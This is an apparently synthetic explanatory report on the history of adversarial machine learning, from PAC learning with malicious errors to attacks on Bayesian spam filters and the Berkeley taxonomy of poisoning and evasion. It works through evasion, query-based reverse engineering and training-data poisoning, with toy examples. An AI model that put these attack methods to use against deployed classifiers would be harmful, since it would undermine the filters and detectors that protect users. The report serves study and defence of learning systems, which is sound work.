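# Adversarial Machine Learning: How the Field Arose and How It Describes Attackers and Defenders

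## What adversarial machine learning studies and who the two sides are

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and of learning methods that resist those attacks. A learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such programs sort e-mail, scan files for viruses, monitor networks for intruders and check whether photographs are genuine. In each of these jobs, someone gains from the program's mistakes, such as a spammer whose advertisement reaches the inbox or a forger whose altered photograph passes as genuine.

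*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) defines the field as the design of learning algorithms that withstand sophisticated attacks and the study of what attackers can and cannot do. The definition includes the study of attackers because they adapt to defences. Spammers, for example, rewrite their messages once a filter starts to catch them. Huang and colleagues borrow a comparison with chess, where a player needs a good strategy and also has to foresee the opponent's reply. Most machine learning has no such opponent, since cats do not change their appearance because a program has learned to recognise them.

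### Classifiers, errors and the assumption that attackers break

The programs at issue are mostly classifiers. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. It gets its rule from a learning algorithm, which works through training data: past examples, each with the right answer attached as a label. In the simplest account the algorithm looks for the rule f that makes the fewest mistakes on those examples, which means the smallest value of

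(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of examples, xᵢ is the i-th message, yᵢ is its label, and L is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. The developer then measures the error rate on test data, which the algorithm did not see during training, since a rule that had merely memorised the training set would look perfect on it.

A classifier with two classes can err in two ways. Security engineers usually treat the harmful class as positive, so a false negative is a harmful input that passes as harmless (spam in the inbox), and a false positive is a harmless input flagged as harmful (an invoice in the spam folder). The two errors rarely do equal harm, and a defender can often reduce one by accepting more of the other. SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that Huang and colleagues used as a test case, eases this tradeoff with a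 third label, "unsure", for messages whose scores fall between two thresholds.

A classifier's error rate on test data predicts its future error rate only if future inputs resemble the test data. Many learning methods therefore assume stationarity, meaning that the training data and the data the classifier later receives come from the same probability distribution. Another common assumption is that the examples are independent of one another, and the two together are abbreviated as i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed". *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists empirical risk minimisation among the methods that depend on stationarity, along with cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back each part of the data in turn for testing.

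An attacker who controls some of the training data, or some of the inputs at test time, can deliberately break the stationarity assumption. A spammer who sends a thousand coordinated messages also breaks independence. Huang and colleagues regard violations of stationarity as the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms. Data also drift without an attacker, as new products and slang appear in email, and engineers handle this by retraining periodically. Retraining is less reliable against an attacker, who can aim each change at the classifier's weak points and slip bad examples into the next round of training data.

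### Attacker, defender, learner and forensic analyst

Huang and colleagues describe the contest as a game with a fixed order of moves. The defender first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, who may know that choice, then picks a procedure for corrupting the training data, the data the trained classifier will later receive, or both. The Berkeley taxonomy of attacks starts from this distinction between the two kinds of data. Next, the algorithm produces a classifier from the training data, and the classifier's predictions are compared with the true labels. Because the defender moves first, it has to commit to an algorithm that will do well against an attack that hasn't been chosen yet.

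Cryptographers tend to call the party trying to make the system fail the adversary, while computer security specialists tend to call it the attacker. This report uses the two words interchangeably. The defender designs or runs the system. The learner is the learning algorithm, or the system built around it, so it is more what is attacked and defended than one of the two sides.

The attacker need not be a real person. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, lists real attackers as only one reason for the research. Another is to find out how badly a system can fail. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails. An adversary deliberately searches for failures. If a powerful adversary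 finds none, that is strong evidence that bad luck will not produce one either.

In multimedia forensics, the defender is a forensic analyst, who infers from an image, video or recording where it came from and whether somebody altered it. Böhme and Kirchner (2016), in *Media Forensics*, explain that the analyst relies on traces that arise as unintended side effects. For example, small manufacturing differences in a camera's sensor leave a noise pattern that can link a photograph to one particular camera, and a region pasted in from elsewhere may lack the expected pattern. The attacker wants the analyst to reach the wrong answer, and the techniques for causing this are called counter-forensics.

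The forensic analyst, like a spam filter, thus has to classify an input while someone may be working to prevent it. In 2018, Barni, Stamm and Tondi noted in *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics* that most forensic tools still did not account for an active adversary.

### Threat models

Calling a system secure means little without saying who it is secure against. Computer security used threat models to specify this well before machine learning needed them. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, which is for people who write Internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) define a threat model as a description of the information, computing power and control of the system available to an attacker. They say it identifies the threats that concern the designer and rules others out of scope. Almost any system will fall to an attacker with enough determination and resources,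 so designers can promise security only if they exclude some threats.

Their own example is the usual threat model for the Internet. It assumes that the two communicating computers have not been compromised and that the attacker has nearly complete control of everything between them. The attacker can read any packet of data, remove it, change it, or insert a forged one without detection. A protocol that keeps a message confidential under these conditions provides definite protection, though not for a user whose computer the attacker has already taken over.

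Carlini and colleagues ask for the same discipline in machine learning. Their main argument is that a claim of robustness, like any scientific claim, must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Without a threat model, they argue, the claim is often either impossible to test or trivially false. For example, the claim that a spam filter is robust is trivially false if the spammer may change a message without limit, because the spammer could turn an advertisement into a dinner invitation. The invitation would pass the filter, but it would no longer advertise anything, so nobody would count this as a failure of the filter. The claim becomes testable once the defender specifies how much of the message the spammer may change.

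Threat models in machine learning typically cover the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Rescorla and Korver's definition does not include goals, but a classifier's defender needs them because some errors do not help any attacker. A virus writer wants a scanner to classify the virus as harmless, and may have no interest in making it flag harmless programs. A stated threat model also limits what testers can count as a break of the defence. If a defender claims robustness to changes up to a certain size, Carlini and colleagues do not accept an attack that uses larger changes as a break, though it may well reveal something useful about the system.

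### Kerckhoffs's principle

A defender has to decide how much to assume the attacker knows. In the nineteenth century, cryptography settled on assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and that its theft by the enemy should cause no trouble. The third is that the correspondents should be able to remember and change the keys easily. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, states the modern version, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys and that the designer should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public. The opposite policy, relying on the secrecy of the design, is called "security through obscurity".

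Claude Shannon stated the principle mathematically in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* in 1949. His "enemy", a term cryptographers took from military use, knows every possible encipherment and the probability of each key, but not which key is in use. Shannon anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often know much less, and he gave two replies. First, if the enemy is unsure which of three ciphers is in use, the choice of cipher can be counted as part of the key, so the assumption grants the enemy less knowledge than it seems to. Second, he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because the enemy will eventually find out the system. He compared it to game theory, which assumes that the opponent discovers one's strategy. The adversary in this tradition is an idealised player whose knowledge the analyst fixes in advance, so that a proof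 or a test can address a precisely defined opponent.

The principle needs some adjustment for learning systems, because a classifier has no obvious key. Huang and colleagues divide what the attacker might know into the learning algorithm, the features (the properties of an input that the algorithm uses) and the data. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, and to be careful about relying on secret features, since many features are standard for their task. They are more willing to let designers rely on secret data, because organisations often protect user data anyway. An attacker who knows all three can reconstruct the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack, but they warn that a defender who always plans for that attacker may be too pessimistic.

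Carlini and colleagues follow Shannon more closely. As a rule, they assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works except for a small secret, which must meet two conditions: the defender can easily replace it if it leaks, and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input can qualify, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output that the model should have given. A training set is a poor choice of secret under the first condition, since a defender whose data have leaked cannot easily produce another million labelled messages. One argument for this stricter rule is that a defence that works against a fully informed attacker also works against one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

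Forensic analysts have a further reason to accept the principle. Böhme and Kirchner (2012), in *Counter-Forensics*, expected that keeping forensic methods secret would fail, since any advantage would be temporary and uncertain. Evidence that leads to a conviction in open court must also survive examination by independent experts, who would learn the methods in the process.

Kerckhoffs's principle still shapes research, including work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes the fully informed attacker as the most common assumption in robustness research, because it allows the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measure of a defence. Convenience also helped make this assumption common, since many researchers published the models and code that others needed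 to test their defences this way.

### A toy spam filter

For example, a simple spam filter might have a list of six words, each with a score that is positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds the scores of the listed words that a message contains and labels the message spam if the total exceeds 2.

| Word | Score | Change open to the spammer | Cost to the spammer |
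|---|---|---|---|
| prize | +3 | disguise it | 3 |
| winner | +3 | disguise it | 1 |
| free | +2 | disguise it | 1 |
| click | +1 | disguise it | 1 |
| meeting | −2 | add it | 1 |
| thesis | −1.5 | add it | 1 |

An advertisement that reads "click for your free prize" scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the filter correctly labels it spam. A note about a thesis meeting scores −3.5 and gets through. The filter makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. A colleague's message that reads "I am free on Tuesday, click here to book a room" scores 3 and is a false positive. An advertisement whose only listed word is "free" scores 2, which does not exceed the threshold, so it is a false negative. Raising the threshold to 3 would let through the colleague's message, but also any advertisement whose only listed word is "winner".

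SpamBayes works similarly, but it learns its scores by counting how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It then combines the scores with a statistical test instead of adding them up.

The last two columns of the table describe the spammer's options. The spammer can disguise a word by misspelling it or breaking it up, so that the filter no longer recognises it and gives it a score of zero, or can add "meeting" or "thesis" to the text. The costs, in arbitrary units, represent how much each change weakens the message as an advertisement. Disguising "prize" costs 3 because the offer depends on the reader understanding that word, and every other single change costs 1. The scores and the threshold belong to the defender, and how much the spammer knows about them depends on the threat model.

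## From malicious errors to spam filters, 1988 to 2005

Learning theorists were studying adversaries well before spammers had learning filters to attack. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of successful learning now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The learner receives random examples of an unknown rule. With high probability, it must produce a rule whose error rate is below a chosen limit ε, whatever probability distribution the examples come from. Valiant at first assumed that every example was correct, but in 1985 he allowed for some incorrect ones. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors (Extended Abstract)*, Kearns and Li (1988) studied how many bad examples a learner can tolerate.

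### Learning from corrupted examples

Kearns and Li assume that each example the learner requests is genuine with probability 1 − β and otherwise comes from an adversary, who may supply anything. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distributions and the internal state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li had no particular attacker in mind. They mention an occasionally faulty teacher and unreliable communication equipment as sources of error, and they made the errors malicious to avoid assuming that errors follow a convenient pattern. They judge the learned rule on genuine examples, so the adversary corrupts only the training data, which would later be called a poisoning attack.

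Their best-known result is that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1% of the examples. The result holds for any class of rules with a minimum of variety, regardless of computing power. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* points out that more data does not help either.

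The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. In this example, advertisements are always spam and personal letters are always legitimate, but the learner does not know how to classify newsletters and invoices. In situation A, newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate. In situation B, the reverse is true. In both situations, advertisements make up 90% of spam and letters 90% of legitimate mail, with newsletters and invoices making up the rest.

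The adversary controls one example in 11. When the learner asks for spam, the adversary sends invoices in situation A and newsletters in situation B. In both situations, every 11 examples of supposed spam contain on average nine advertisements, one newsletter and one invoice. The adversary does the same with the legitimate examples. The learner can therefore only guess which situation it is in, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail. An adversary who controls more than one example in 11 can produce the same mixture by sending genuine examples part of the time.

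Random errors do much less damage. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts Valiant's malicious model with "benign" noise, which flips each label independently with a fixed probability below one half. Kearns and Li cite a result by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird that, for some classes of rules, efficient algorithms can tolerate any such probability. For these classes, 40% of the labels can be wrong at random, but 9.1% is too many if an adversary chooses the errors.

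Kearns and Li also proved that learning is possible when malicious errors are rare enough. If the malicious error rate β is below a quarter of the target error ε, a learner with enough data can choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, at least when the number of possible rules is finite, though the search may take impractically long. A learner given examples of only one class tolerates far fewer errors. For rules that require certain yes-or-no features, out of n, to all be true, it tolerates an error rate of less than ε/(n − 1). With 101 features and a target error of 10%, that is less than one bad example in a thousand.

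### Attacks on working systems

By 2002, researchers were attacking working detectors by changing their inputs after training. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, David Wagner and Paolo Soto (2002) studied a detector that monitors the requests a program makes to the operating system and raises an alarm at unfamiliar sequences. They showed that an intruder can mix harmless requests with harmful ones until the sequence looks normal. That same year, Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues moulded artificial fingers from gelatine that commercial fingerprint readers accepted. In both of these evasion attacks, the researchers worked out by hand what the system would accept.

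Spam filters gave researchers a target that learned from data and that anyone could install at home. Bayesian filters, which use Bayes' rule to combine the evidence from individual words, spread after the programmer Paul Graham published an essay recommending them in August 2002. A few months later, Graham warned in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that a filter's errors came partly from "a live human spammer working actively to defeat your filter". In January 2003, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, reported in *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) that spammers had begun to respond to POPFile and similar programs.

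Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that spammers can get past a Bayesian filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. These are also the spammer's two options against the toy filter. Graham was still catching more than 99.7% of his spam, and he expected this to last because the most useful good words are the names of a person's friends and the terms used in that person's work. These words differ for each recipient, and he thought spammers had no way of finding them out.

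### One spam filter trained against another

Graham-Cumming tested that claim on his own program, POPFile, and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile let through only 0.04% of the altered messages. In the second, he also included a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when somebody opens the message. Whenever a message got through, he used its added words to train another Bayesian filter. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message past POPFile. He called attacks without feedback passive and attacks with feedback active.

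An e-mail program can easily prevent the active attack by not loading remote images. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, a blog post about the presentation, welcomed Microsoft's decision to make this the default in Outlook Express. On a programmers' mailing list, Skip Montanaro objected that Graham-Cumming didn't need to send 10,000 messages because he could have taken words from his own public writing. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this too. He had collected uncommon words that appeared near his e-mail address on the web, and his filter treated about 40% of them as purely legitimate. The method was less effective than feedback but practical, so Graham had been too confident that a recipient's vocabulary would stay secret.

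Others soon tested passive attacks on more filters. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added words to one short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each message length. The filter CRM114 caught every version. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes labelled 943 of the 1,000 versions legitimate and 57 unsure. With 100 random dictionary words, it labelled none legitimate but 978 unsure. Graham-Cumming notes the criticism that the test messages had minimal headers, while most Bayesian filters rely heavily on header information. Wittel and Wu thought Graham-Cumming's active attack was too laborious to use on one person but possibly worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter.

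For his 2006 article, Graham-Cumming also tried to corrupt the training of a filter that retrained itself on every message it classified. He sent it spam messages that each contained a single random eight-letter word, which diluted the statistics for every real spam word. The share of spam it caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%, but this took 341,700 extra messages against 10,075 real ones, so about 97% of the mail was poison. Kearns and Li's adversary needs to control only 9.1% of the training examples to rule out 90% accuracy, but it chooses the most damaging example each time, and Kearns and Li chose the distributions in their proof to suit it best.

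### Spam filtering as a game with costs

None of these experiments could show what the best possible attack would be. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked out that attack for one kind of filter and then designed a filter to resist it.

Their game has two players, named Classifier and Adversary. Adversary may turn a harmful input x into another input A(x), but cannot touch legitimate ones. Each change to a feature has a cost, and W(x, A(x)) is the total. Adversary also receives a utility U_A that depends on the predicted and the true class, and it tries to maximise the average of

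U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))

where C is the classifier and y the true class. A spammer will therefore not alter a message so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product. Classifier has its own utility U_C for each combination of predicted and true class, and may also pay to measure features. Measurement costs matter in counter-terrorism, for example, where collecting information takes staff and equipment, but they are negligible for e-mail.

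Dalvi and colleagues analysed one move by each side. Classifier first learns from untampered data as if it had no opponent, Adversary finds the best attack on that classifier, and Classifier then adapts to the attack. Dalvi and colleagues assume that both players know all of each other's costs and utilities, and that Adversary knows the entire first classifier. Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. The paper states that one always exists if each possible change either costs one unit or is forbidden, but the method doesn't rely on it because computing an equilibrium is generally intractable and assumes that the opponent plays perfectly.

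That first classifier is naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. It is "naive" because it treats the words in a message as independent of one another within each class. This assumption turns the odds that a message is spam into a sum:

log [P(+|x) / P(−|x)] = log [P(+) / P(−)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|+) / P(xᵢ|−)]

Here + means spam, − means legitimate, and each term on the right is the log-odds contributed by one feature. The toy filter's scores are terms of this kind. If they are natural logarithms, a score of +3 means that "prize" is about 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail.

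The filter flags a message when the sum exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much each kind of error matters. In the experiments, a correct decision scored 1, a missed spam message scored −1, and a blocked legitimate message scored −10, −100 or −1,000. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the filter flags a message only if it is more than (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. With a penalty of 1,000, the required odds are about 500 to 1.

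### The cheapest disguise

The amount by which a flagged message exceeds the threshold is its gap, and Adversary has to close the gap as cheaply as possible. Dalvi and colleagues write this as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Let δ be 1 if Adversary makes a particular change and 0 if not. The task is then to

minimise Σ (cost × δ), subject to Σ (reduction in log-odds × δ) ≥ gap

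with at most one new value for each feature. They call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. Adversary uses it only if it costs less than the gain from getting the message through.

On the toy filter, "click for your free prize" scores 6 and the threshold is 2, so the spammer must remove 4 points. No single change is enough, since disguising "prize" removes 3 points at a cost of 3, and every other change removes at most 2 points at a cost of 1. Disguising "free" and adding "meeting" together remove exactly 4 points at a total cost of 2, and no other pair of cost-1 changes removes enough. The altered message scores 2, which does not exceed the threshold, so it reaches the inbox. The spammer will make the changes if getting through is worth more than 2.

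One can check the combinations of six words by hand, but with thousands of words the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It resembles packing a knapsack by choosing items that reach a target value at the least weight. Dalvi and colleagues round the log-odds to a grid and build up the answer one feature at a time, which gives a solution as precise as the grid allows.

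Classifier's reply is to ask which original messages the spammer would have turned into the one it has received. It replaces the ordinary probability of seeing message x′ in spam with

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The sum includes x′ itself if a spammer would have sent it unaltered.

In the toy case, suppose that before the attack 400 spam messages and one legitimate message contained "click", "free" and "prize", while seven spam messages and one legitimate message contained "click", "prize" and "meeting". These numbers roughly match scores of 6 and 2. Once the spammers disguise their 400 messages, the second combination appears in 407 spam messages and one legitimate message, so an adversary-aware filter treats it as evidence of spam and flags it. The first combination now appears only in the legitimate message, so the filter can let that message through.

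Listing every possible original would take too long for a real filter. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the easiest disguise for some message, it is also the easiest disguise for any version of that message that already has some of the changes. The filter can therefore find the relevant features by undoing one change at a time. In their experiments, counting only the originals that differed from x′ in one feature worked well.

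They tested this on two e-mail collections. One, Ling-Spam, contains 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Adversary gained 20 points for each spam message that got past the filter, and lost points for changing the message. The gain offset the penalty for about 20 added words, or 200 added characters when the penalty depended on length, or 20 words replaced by synonyms. The table gives the number of spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for a false positive was 10 points.

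| Attack on Ling-Spam | Missed by ordinary naive Bayes (of 481) | Missed by the adversary-aware filter (of 481) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, equal cost | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When every added word had the same cost, the spammer got every message past ordinary naive Bayes, and the aware filter completely undid the damage. The aware filter blocked one legitimate message in the synonym test and none in the others, while ordinary naive Bayes blocked two with or without an attack. As in the toy example, legitimate messages that look like unaltered spam are less likely to be blocked when spammers rarely send unaltered spam.

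These results are for an attacker who behaves exactly as the defence expects. The filter knew the spammer's budget and prices, and the simulated spammer attacked the old filter, unaware that the defender had replaced it. To partly model a spammer who reacts, Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for several rounds. After each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and attacked that model. The aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but both sides kept changing their strategies. When spammers add a good word, it becomes common in spam and the next filter stops treating it as good. The spammers then drop it, the word again appears mainly in legitimate mail, and a later filter treats it as good again.

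### What it costs to learn about a filter

Kearns and Li had assumed an adversary with complete knowledge, and Dalvi and colleagues did the same. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic, since real attackers have to learn about a classifier from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. They studied learning by experiment, in which the attacker can send the classifier any input and see whether it is flagged. Theorists call each such test a membership query. A spammer could do this by opening an account with an e-mail provider and sending test messages to it.

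The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it accepts. A cost function a(x) states how much worse each input x is for the attacker than the ideal one, such as the advertisement with the best sales pitch. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost among all the inputs that the classifier c accepts:

MAC(c, a) = min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0

Lowd and Meek call finding such an input adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A class of classifiers is ACRE learnable if the attacker can always succeed with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the size of the classifier's description. If the attacker can only guarantee a cost within k times the minimum, the class is ACRE k-learnable. An ACRE attacker needs only one low-cost input that gets through and may remain ignorant of most of the classifier, whereas a PAC learner must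 find a rule that is accurate over a whole distribution of inputs.

Lowd and Meek's main results concern linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as naive Bayes and the toy filter do. If the features are continuous numbers, the attacker can recover the weights almost exactly. It starts from the flagged input and changes features one by one to match the accepted input until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have some weight, so the attacker repeatedly halves the interval along that feature to find an input almost on the boundary. It then moves each other feature until the verdict flips again and calculates that feature's weight from the distance moved. The best attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because nothing limits how far a continuous feature can move. The attacker can come as close to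 the minimum cost as it likes with polynomially many queries.

Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder for the attacker because each can change only once. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. If all changes count equally, however, an attacker can always find an accepted message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with an accepted message and undoes its differences from the ideal advertisement one by one, keeping each reversal if the filter still accepts the message. The attacker then tries to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one. If some accepted message needed fewer than half as many changes, one of its changes would have more effect on the filter than the two weakest current ones together, and the attacker would find that replacement.

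A spammer who knows the toy filter's six words but none of its scores could start from the note about a thesis meeting and undo its differences from the advertisement one at a time. The note lacks "click", "free" and "prize", and it contains "meeting" and "thesis". Restoring "click" and then "free" leaves the score below the threshold. Restoring "prize" as well raises it to 2.5, so the spammer keeps that word disguised. Removing "meeting" is safe because the score is then only 1.5, but removing "thesis" is not. After five queries the spammer has the advertisement with two changes, a disguised "prize" and an added "thesis", and no single change would have been enough.

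Under the toy filter's actual costs, however, this message has a cost of 4, twice that of the best attack. The method counts every change equally, so its guarantee does not cover a spammer who minds losing "prize" more than other words.

Lowd and Meek tried an improved version of the algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. The filters used almost 290,000 features, of which the attacker could try 23,000 English words. The median attack changed 23 words and took about 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and changed 10 words and took about 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. In half of the attacks, the number of words changed was at most about 14% above the minimum for naive Bayes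 and 17% above it for maximum entropy. No attack exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a word that changed the verdict.

A quarter of a million test messages is a lot to send for one advertisement, and far more than Graham-Cumming's 10,000. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut the median to about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy, although the attacks then needed a few more changes. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer who knew the field would need far fewer queries.

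In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how much different kinds of knowledge help a spammer who only adds words. The attacker now wants a list of good words that will work on many messages. The table shows how many words the spammer would have to add to get a typical blocked spam message, or half of all blocked spam, into the inbox. The ranges reflect different collections of English text.

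| What the spammer uses | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Words common in English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words common in English but rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| Test queries to the filter | about 30 | about 30 |

Adding random words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already doing it. A spammer who chose words using news articles and an archive of spam, both publicly available, could get past the filter with several times fewer added words than one who used common words, without sending any test messages. A spammer with access to the filter needed even fewer. Defenders could now ask how much a given piece of information helped an attacker, and whether it was worth withholding.

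Both papers tested filters that stayed the same while the attacker experimented. Lowd and Meek asked whether what a spammer learned about a filter would still help after the filter was retrained. Their preliminary tests suggested that frequent retraining helps considerably, especially if it gives more weight to the newest examples. According to Graham-Cumming, retraining worked in these tests even when the new training data included the spammer's altered messages.

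## The first taxonomy of attacks and the naming of the field, 2006 to 2011

By 2005, researchers had results on corrupted training data, spam filters and intrusion detectors, but no common vocabulary for comparing attacks. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). They asked whether an adversary can manipulate a learning system into permitting a specific attack, and whether an adversary can degrade it so badly that administrators have to switch it off. They also asked what defences exist and what new weaknesses machine learning might add to a system.

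Their running example is an intrusion detection system that learns to distinguish normal network traffic from break-ins. They use "attack" only for actions against the learner, and "intrusion" for actions against the computers it protects. An attacker who sends harmless traffic to mislead the detector during training is attacking the learner, even though no intrusion has happened yet.

### Influence, security violation and specificity

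The taxonomy classifies an attack by its influence, the security violation it causes and its specificity. Influence describes whether the attack affects training. In a causative attack, the attacker alters the training data, which changes what the system learns. In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not affect training but looks for weaknesses in the trained classifier, either by sending it disguised inputs or by probing it for information.

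The security violation can affect integrity or availability. In an integrity violation, harmful inputs pass as harmless, so the errors are false negatives. In an availability violation, the system makes so many errors that it becomes unusable. These errors are usually false positives, such as legitimate messages in the spam folder, although the 2006 definition includes both kinds.

Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which aim at one input or a small set of inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker accepts any error from a wide class. Deep learning researchers later used "targeted" for an attack that aims at a particular wrong label. The three properties vary independently, so Barreno (2008) counted at least eight classes of attack in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*.

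Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrated the taxonomy with attacks on a spam filter.

| Class | Example | Targeted version | Indiscriminate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity | Send harmless messages that contain the words of a planned advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept them | Prepare the filter for one advertisement | Prepare it for any of many variants |
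| Causative availability | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block legitimate mail | Block one message | Block much of the victim's mail |
| Exploratory integrity | Disguise spam so that it gets past the trained filter | Get one chosen message through | Get any message through |
| Exploratory availability | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's mail | Flood one inbox | Flood any of several inboxes |

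To illustrate the causative integrity attack, they imagine a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words can't tell the two messages apart, so if it learns that the first is legitimate, it will also accept the second. The attack fails if the spam campaign starts before the filter retrains, and it is harder if the advertisement needs a word such as "Viagra" that already strongly indicates spam.

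The toy filter illustrates a causative availability attack. Suppose an attacker sends spam containing "meeting" and "thesis" until retraining raises the scores of these words from −2 and −1.5 to +1.5 and +1. The note about a thesis meeting then scores 2.5 instead of −3.5, and the filter blocks it.

The exploratory availability example fits less well because it doesn't depend on a mistake by the filter, which is right to let the bounced messages through since they aren't spam. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this class on learning components. They suspected that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to deny service. In one of their hypothetical cases, the attacker does exploit a classifier's decisions, by sending intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate computer so that the system blocks that computer.

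They also used the taxonomy to sort earlier work. Lowd and Meek's attacks on spam filters are exploratory integrity attacks, while Kearns and Li's adversary can carry out any causative attack. A causative integrity attack from 2006 targeted Polygraph, a program that learns to recognise computer worms that change their appearance. James Newsome and colleagues put the same irrelevant features, which they called red herrings, into every worm that Polygraph would train on. Polygraph learned to treat these features as necessary in a worm, so later worms escaped detection by leaving them out.

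The original taxonomy did not include privacy, although Barreno and colleagues remarked in 2006 that a classifier's decision boundary might reveal confidential information about its training data. By 2011, Huang and colleagues had added privacy as a third kind of security violation, in which the attacker obtains information that compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. The attacker may probe a trained classifier or plant training examples that make it reveal more about the other examples. Huang and colleagues discuss privacy separately because it differs qualitatively from the other two violations. For protection, they favour differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases.

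Researchers now more often call causative attacks "poisoning" and the most common exploratory attacks "evasion", as Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) do in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. "Exploratory" is broader than "evasion" because it also covers an attacker who only wants to learn something about the classifier.

### The game behind the taxonomy

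The three axes fill in the details of Huang and colleagues' game, in which the defender commits to a learning algorithm before the attacker moves. Huang and colleagues write A(train) for the attacker's procedure for corrupting the training data, and A(eval) for the procedure for corrupting what the trained classifier later receives. The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has. An exploratory attacker has only A(eval), while a causative attacker can use both procedures. The other two axes determine what the attacker gains. In the 2010 version of the game, Barreno and colleagues add up a cost to the defender over all the inputs that the trained classifier receives:

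Σ C(x, f(x), y)

Here f(x) is the classifier's label for input x, and y is the true label. In an integrity attack, false negatives have the high costs, and in an availability attack, false positives do. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, and an indiscriminate attack spreads it over many. The 2010 version also lets the attacker choose these inputs after training, using whatever the attacker knows about the classifier or can learn by querying it. Dalvi and colleagues had instead given the defender the last move.

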